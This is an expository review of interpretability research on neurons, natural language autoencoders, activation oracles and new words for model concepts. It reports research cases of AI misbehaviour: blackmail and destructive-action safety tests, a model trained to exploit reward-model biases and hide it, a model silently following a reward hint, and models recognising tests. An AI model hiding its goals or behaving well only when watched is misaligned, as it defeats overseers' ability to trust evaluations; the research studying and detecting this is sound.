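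*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. Shone and Dunlap read the contributions using a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words, taken from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

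One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Its automated label describes when it is active and does not include John. SAE labels that rely on activating texts can also miss what a feature adds.

Only some neurons matter at any moment. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai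 (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so explaining a single prediction may become harder as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

Neurons avoid the problems of seed and size better than any SAE because they are part of the model. They still need labels, and one category may involve many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. For known concepts, neurons have some of the same limits as SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples,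 though they steer models about as well as trained methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to break models down completely into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's shift toward research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

### What causal tests add

A feature can be active on a certain kind of text without affecting what the model does, so causal tests change something inside the model and check for an effect. Such tests showed which feature carried the S in "short", and that removing the unstable features does GPT-2 little harm. Bhalla and colleagues also used one to test whether Llama's curves affect its output. When they moved an activation gradually from the typical position for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", the output word probabilities changed just as smoothly.

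But a direction can have a reliable effect without representing one category. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Someone who tested it at only one strength would have named it after one task, and the test would have seemed to confirm the name. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steered toward one task when added alone, but toward an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so the model may never use them on ordinary text, but a steering test alone would not show whether it does.

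Tigges and colleagues tested how well written descriptions capture what a neuron responds to. Their descriptions predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy to distinguish from text that activates the neuron. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off. A language model given only the description then estimated how active the neuron would have been on each token, and the researchers substituted these estimates for its real activity. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Some of the remaining 27 per cent must be ordinary prediction error, but some may reflect the part of the neuron's category that the description leaves out.

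## Evaluation awareness: translating activations into text

Researchers can test a written description of a neuron by having a language model use it to estimate the neuron's activity. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) applies a similar test to a description of a whole activation. One model describes the activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training improves both models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's internal representation that it is being tested, whether or not it says so.

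Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. One of Anthropic's scenarios tests whether Claude resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. If Claude recognises the scenario as a test, it may behave well for that reason alone. Recent Claude models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but a model could also suspect one without mentioning it.

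### Training the verbaliser and the reconstructor

An NLA involves three copies of one language model. The target model stays as it is and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only *z* and outputs its estimate of the activation, ĥ. Training minimises the average squared error:

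L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression because the correct answer, *h*, is known. There is no correct explanation for the verbaliser to copy, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that lead to a smaller reconstruction error more likely.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

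Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. This would not mean that the explanations cover 70 per cent of the model's concepts, because missing a small variation in the activations adds little to the error, even though that variation can strongly affect what the model does.

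Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on pairs of activations and text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not reward explanations for being true. To test whether they became more informative anyway, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from context. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

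### From rabbit to mouse

An explanation could help the reconstructor without describing anything that affects the target model's behaviour. To test this, the researchers edited explanations. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation for the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun the second line. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, then ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. They added a multiple of the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at the line break.

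With a large enough multiple, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5 but not in Opus 4.6. The Haiku edit was at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning, so the choice of layer may be part of the problem in Opus 4.6.

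The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment is better evidence. The model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not add the word "odd" or any number, so it seems to have changed something that the choice depended on. However, the behaviour varied with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

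### Measuring evaluation awareness

In one transcript of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A second language model graded each explanation for evaluation awareness, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one grade was positive. The grader's judgements matched those of two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 explanations.

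Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the explanations showed evaluation awareness in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate of awareness was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations on claude.ai. The grader also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

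These percentages are sensitive to small errors because a single flagged explanation is enough to count a transcript as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. The same error would also raise the figure for real conversations, so the gap between tests and real use is more informative than either percentage alone.

The researchers also tried to change how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. They computed steering directions from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a similar one that did not. Adding these directions raised measured awareness in all six tests, and subtracting them lowered it. This shows that the NLA responds to the activations and not only to the text. But since the directions came from prompts that mentioned testing, the result does not show that suspicion takes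 the same form when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The researchers had Claude rewrite the user prompts in eleven tests to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

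Nobody can observe what the model believed, so there is no ground truth to check these measurements against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measurements move in the expected direction. An awareness score of 20 per cent does not mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. The method can also miss awareness that the model states in its response. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

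### What the model treats as a test

"Evaluation awareness" is the researchers' category, and the grader applied it to explanations that may describe different things. One from the blackmail test read "this is a safety evaluation context". Others read "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). The first suggests that the model suspects someone is checking its conduct. The other two may only identify a type of problem, which the model could recognise without thinking that anyone will mark its answer.

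Opus 4.6 might put contrived moral dilemmas, coding benchmarks and exam questions in one category or in three. The realism edits do not separate these possibilities, because the rewritten chemistry question also lost its lettered options and no longer looked like an exam. A researcher could investigate this by sorting the explanations without a grader's definition, or by running a triad test on the activations behind them. If only the contrived dilemmas affected how the model behaved, a single awareness score would be misleading.

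The suspicion might also come from the verbaliser. It is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can recognise the same benchmarks, and it might identify one from traces of the text in an activation even if the target model had not. Asking the target model afterwards whether it was in a test has a similar problem, because the model could reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed. It might also answer dishonestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbaliser is less able to draw new conclusions because it sees only one activation at a time, which is plausible.

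### An audit with a known answer

NLAs are easier to judge when researchers already know what the model was trained to hide. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

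Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA's explanations sometimes described a habit as a known reward-model bias, or even named the Oxford study, but they did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

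The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but the researchers had made the verbaliser from the misaligned model, which had already learned about the Oxford study. The explanations may therefore have drawn on the verbaliser's memory as well as the activation. An auditor looking for a secret can use an explanation from either source, but one drawn from memory would be weak evidence of what the target model was representing at that moment. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which matches earlier findings about where the model represents them. This is some evidence that the explanations depend on the activation.

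Most of the audits still failed. Agents that could search the model's first-stage training text, which contained the invented documents, usually found the Oxford study almost immediately, and an NLA didn't help them further.

### How English shapes the explanations

Researchers do not give an NLA a list of categories or a question to answer, so its explanations can include things they had not considered. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The explanations led them to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

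Human categories still enter during the warm start. Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from a prompt to imagine which four or five features of a text another language model would use to predict the next words. The prompt suggested types of feature such as grammar, style, genre and the logic of an argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that it "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' format, short paragraphs with topic headings, lasted through the rest of training, and some of their categories may have too. One explanation that the grader counted as showing evaluation awareness began "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context". The model may represent evaluations as a genre, or the verbaliser may have learned from the summaries to describe texts by genre.

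A penalty during the main training also discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their FVE rose, because the two models had developed a code that people could not read. Training therefore needs constraints beyond the reconstruction error to keep the explanations readable.

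The finished NLAs seem to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of their explanations. Rewording an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which would be surprising if the information were hidden in the exact wording. These checks might not reveal a phrase whose meaning had shifted. If the verbaliser used "suspicious" for a broader state that English has no word for, "distrustful" might work just as well for the reconstructor, and a human reader would misunderstand both.

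An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 also leaves 20 to 40 per cent of the variation unexplained. Some of this may be noise, or detail that does not fit in 500 tokens, but some may reflect distinctions that English has no ready phrase for. The verbaliser may leave these out or use the nearest familiar description, as an investigator might write "green" for the Rossel islanders' "fresh tree leaf". Other researchers have coined new words for a model's concepts, but the warm start trains the verbaliser to use existing ones. Some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model trained to misbehave when a secret trigger appears may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

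### Confabulation

NLA explanations often include false details, which the researchers call confabulations. The explanations of the rabbit couplet included a quoted line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. An explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that was not in the passage. Confabulations remained common throughout training, while the explanations became less well written.

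Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in explanations with the original text, and found three patterns:

- **Themes are more reliable than details.** A claim that a text concerns Korean history is more likely to be true than a claim that it names a certain king.
- **Repeated claims are more reliable.** The researchers explained the last ten tokens of each text, and the claims that appeared at several of them were more often true.
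- **True claims help the reconstructor more.** Deleting a true claim usually increased the error more than deleting a false one. The difference was too noisy to settle whether any single claim was true.

All these checks concern claims about the text's content, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about what the model suspects or intends cannot be checked against the text, and the same patterns might not hold for them. Repetition may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbaliser to repeat the same mistake.

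The researchers used other methods for claims about the model's internal processes. In one case, they asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

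### Tools that answer questions

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone it should take. Others were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The rest trained the oracle to predict the text just before or after the activations, which did not require people to choose categories.

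The oracles could then answer questions unlike those in their training. In one test, other models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals.

An overseer can ask an oracle directly whether a model suspects it is being tested, but the question supplies the category. If researchers had asked whether Opus 4.6 took the user for a Russian speaker, an oracle could have answered yes because the idea was plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by about ten percentage points. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a fabricated explanation involving memorable brand names. The researchers found such fabrications harder to recognise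 than an NLA's because they were built around the question.

Oracles are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer by reading that text. Its answer could then be correct without showing how the target model interpreted the text. NLAs partly share this weakness, since their explanations sometimes quote the context word for word. According to the paper, the largest improvements will probably come from better unsupervised training, the part that depends least on questions people have chosen.

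*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts a list of concepts between the activation and the answer. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, much as a sparse autoencoder does. A decoder receives only those concepts and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot tailor the concepts to it. The encoder and decoder first train together to predict how web text continues. The decoder then trains on questions about what a model assumes about its user, such as their job or marital status.

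Researchers can check the decoder's answers against the list of active concepts. Llama 3.1 8B usually explains its refusals of harmful requests by citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. This is weak support for the decoder's answer, although Huang and colleagues treat it as independent support. The same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for other reasons, and the question offered only two options. It would be useful to check whether the concept is equally active for harmless requests.

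Another example is more convincing. Llama often outputs the false claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Reading the numbers as dates could explain the mistake, because September 11 comes after September 9. When the decoder was asked what else the model was considering, about 30 per cent of its answers mentioned dates and times, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, so this example has causal evidence from outside the decoder.

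### Use in monitoring

An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains. In May 2026, the compute this required made it impractical to use an NLA on every token of a long transcript or to monitor a model throughout its training. A probe needs much less compute, but it detects only the category its makers chose.

The need for tools that translate activations into text has grown as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now uses these tools to monitor deployed models, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

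## New words for a model's concepts

A natural language autoencoder has to describe every activation in existing English, so when no phrase fits, it may use the nearest familiar one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin new words, or neologisms, instead. Their premise is that people and machines categorize the world differently. Some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and those that look familiar probably differ from ours in ways nobody has noticed.

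Hewitt and colleagues' best example is from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised experts with the 37th move of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the general idea behind the move is still unclear. They also discuss a single neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which OpenAI researchers found and named the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that the model's concept only partly overlaps with the human one.

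Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary English may be able to express any concept, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to use. English speakers could manage without the word "house", but they could not then make "houseboat" and "courthouse" from it. Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines surpass people, because people will lack the concepts that make the machines better. As a reply to the objection that better models will come to share our concepts, this is convincing for Go, but less so for language models, which learn from human text.

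They also acknowledge that naming a concept does not explain it. Frake complained about books full of native words in brackets, and sentiment_M would be no more informative than those words unless researchers could find out what it covers.

### Teaching a model a word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed a way to give a new word a meaning and then ask a model about it. They used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google.

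1. Take 700 questions and have a stronger language model write three answers to each that show a concept, such as answering in a single sentence. Gemma's ordinary answers serve as a contrast.
2. Add a new token to Gemma's vocabulary. Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model, starts as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word ("accurate" or "single").
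3. After each question, add a request that contains the new word, such as "Give me a ~concept answer."
4. Freeze the rest of the model and adjust only the new embedding until the request makes the example answers probable.
5. Ask Gemma what the word means.

The loss for step 4 depends on how much more probable an answer *y* to a prompt *x* has become since training began:

r(y) = log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

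L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(β r(y⁺))

Here p₀ is the probability before training, y⁺ is the example answer, y⁻ is the ordinary answer, and β is a scaling factor. The first term falls as the example answer becomes more probable relative to the ordinary one. The second term falls as the example answer becomes more probable in absolute terms, so training cannot succeed only by making the ordinary answer less likely.

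The model behaves as before when the new word is absent. Hewitt and colleagues check the model's description of the word with a plug-in test, in which they replace the word in the request with the description and measure whether the answers change in the same way. The score is how far a request moves the answers from Gemma's ordinary ones towards the examples, as a percentage of the gap between the two. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a request that brought the average down to 22 would score 50 per cent.

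| Concept | New word (per cent) | Long description (per cent) | Best one-word synonym (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | voluminous, 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | identical, 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | statement, 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | single, 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | unparalleled, 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | nonfunctional, 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | tiny, 24 |

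Scores above 100 mean the answers went further than the examples. To get the long descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a larger model, Gemini, turn the replies into one instruction. They also taught Gemma words for five more specific concepts, such as references to islands. Four of these words worked about as well as describing the concept in English.

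### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a new word trained on single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a failure until they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions. Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which would score 65 per cent on the measure above. The same request cut Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they look wrong to people but affect the model much as the new word does. Another is "unrivaled", which makes Gemma flatter the user.

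"Lack" may even have been a better description than the researchers' own. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both papers, reports that asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone as "lack" or the new word. The new word apparently encodes the style of the examples as well as their length.

Examples alone cannot settle what a new word means. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and cannot be sure whether the word means a rabbit, part of a rabbit or something else. Demichelis (2026) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that machines face the same problem. A model given single-sentence answers as examples could learn "one sentence", "terse" or some mixture of the two.

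The wording of the request may explain part of these synonyms' effect. Asking for a "detailed" answer produced slightly fewer words than making no special request (733 against 778), so any such request may shorten the answer a little. The wording cannot explain the whole effect, because asking for a "record" answer left the number of sentences unchanged.

In at least two cases, Gemma seems to have described the word an embedding started from rather than what training added. The embedding for short answers began as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself, which alone scored 27 per cent. The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which had much effect on how often Gemma used "like". A stricter plug-in test would compare each synonym with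 the starting word and with random words in the same request.

### A name or a command

The plug-in test measures the effect of a description, but not where the description came from. Gemma's reply containing "lack" began with an invented etymology, in which the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". The other synonyms in the reply, such as "void" and "zero", fit this etymology. The reply does not read like a report of a learned concept, even though one of the synonyms worked.

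A description can also score well by asking for something different from the request that produced the examples. The examples of wrong answers came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise incorrect answers, which did not call for gibberish. The description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, and to include misspellings. It scored 127 per cent because gibberish counts as a wrong answer.

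Some descriptions of a new word may be guesses based on its effects. Each of the 12 questions ended with a request for a "~concept answer", so Gemma's replies often displayed the behaviour they were meant to describe. When the researchers asked about the word for using "like", many of the replies were full of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's summary drew more on this repetition than on what Gemma said about the word. According to the summary of their work, they do not yet know when self-description works.

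Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested more directly whether a model can use a new word as a name. Their main aim was to tie harmful behaviour to a word that users cannot type, but in a pilot on two small Qwen models they ran two simpler tests. They checked whether the model could tell which answers showed the behaviour, and whether it made the same choice between two answers regardless of their order. Words taught only through prompts like "Give me a ... answer" failed in 11 of 12 trials. Words taught through questions about example answers, such as whether an answer contained the behaviour, passed in 17 of 18.

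A word can therefore make a model produce a behaviour without enabling it to recognise that behaviour, so the model's explanation of the word would have to come from another source. The pilot used different models and concepts from the original study, but its result is still the best evidence that the original training teaches the word as a command rather than a name. Africa and Holmes also found that a model's own synonyms did not bring its activations close to those produced by the word. However, they had already fine-tuned the model with the word, which may have increased the distance.

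New words can behave like ordinary ones in some respects. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B a word for answers suited to children. Adding "not" before it produced more technical answers, and "anti-" produced more technical ones still. When they asked Mistral what the word meant, its answers sometimes included made-up words, such as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were probably failed attempts to write the new word, so they may not be the model's names for its own concepts.

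### Where the concepts came from

For all seven concepts in the table, the researchers started with an instruction in plain English, such as to flatter the user as much as possible, and chose the questions, the starting word and the measure of success. The new words were therefore second names for categories that people already had. Plain English can work just as well for such categories. In the study by Park and colleagues, the new word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap and an ordinary instruction closed 94.8 per cent. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7 per cent and the new word 69.2 per cent.

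Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine concept with a word for "likely" answers, those to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. They sampled many answers from Gemini and kept those that were probable enough, so nobody had to say what such answers have in common. With the new word, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers met the standard, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead.

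Short answers are often likely, and 63 per cent of these answers were also short. But the word did not simply mean "short", because when the researchers asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, 24 per cent were likely and only 4 per cent were short. The researchers still chose probability as the property to study. The experiment tested whether Gemma could produce likely answers, not whether it could explain them. The earlier paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also included a word for what a model itself treats as a good response.

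A researcher could go further by collecting answers that activate an unlabelled feature in a sparse autoencoder, training a new word on them, and asking the model about that word. The category would then come from the model's activations, though the autoencoder would add its own distortions. Some later work has different goals, such as *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which trains words for skills and aims to combine them without changing the model's weights. A November 2026 review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still described concepts that do not fit human categories as underexplored.

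### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so people had much less influence on its categories than on a language model's. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the system for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

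They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so each position supplies a contrast between the line it prefers and the lines it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in its activations that separates them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step *t*

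Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Minimising this sum keeps most of those numbers at zero. A *v* of all zeros would also satisfy the condition, so it has to be ruled out. The researchers did not need to name a concept or mark which positions contained it. They then found other positions that met the same condition and used them as examples.

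Two filters reduced the list of concepts. The first required an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. The researchers trained this student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. The requirement for a suitable student removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct *v* better than patterns in human games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 per cent passed both filters.

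Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases. They first attempted puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each phase had about four puzzles per concept, and nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
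|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but those counts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the published figure suggests.

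In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and come out ahead. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The researchers say it is not obvious what the two examples have in common, and the method does not describe the concept in words.

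### What teaching shows and what the filters remove

The results suggest that people can learn something from a machine's examples without having a word for it, but they do not show that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may simply have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. The experiment with the student network makes this explanation more plausible, because training the network on one concept's positions also improved its play in random positions more than training on random positions did.

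A control group of grandmasters who studied a random mixture of AlphaZero's puzzles would help to separate the two explanations. A pile sort would also help, because if grandmasters who had studied the solutions could sort new puzzles into the same groups as AlphaZero's directions did, that would be much better evidence that they had learned its categories. The teaching is also unusually easy to grade in chess, since AlphaZero plays better than any person and its move can serve as the right answer. Researchers have no such standard for how a language model classifies dishonesty.

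The filters suit a search for useful lessons, but they would be risky in a search for everything a system distinguishes. Many of the rejected directions may have been familiar ideas or accidents of a single position. Others may have been real concepts that a student could not learn from a few examples, and an overseer would have particular reason to worry about those. The novelty filter also treats anything that can be reconstructed from human games as known to people. It would therefore discard any pattern that chess players follow without having noticed it, much as Tzeltal speakers group plants they have no collective name for.
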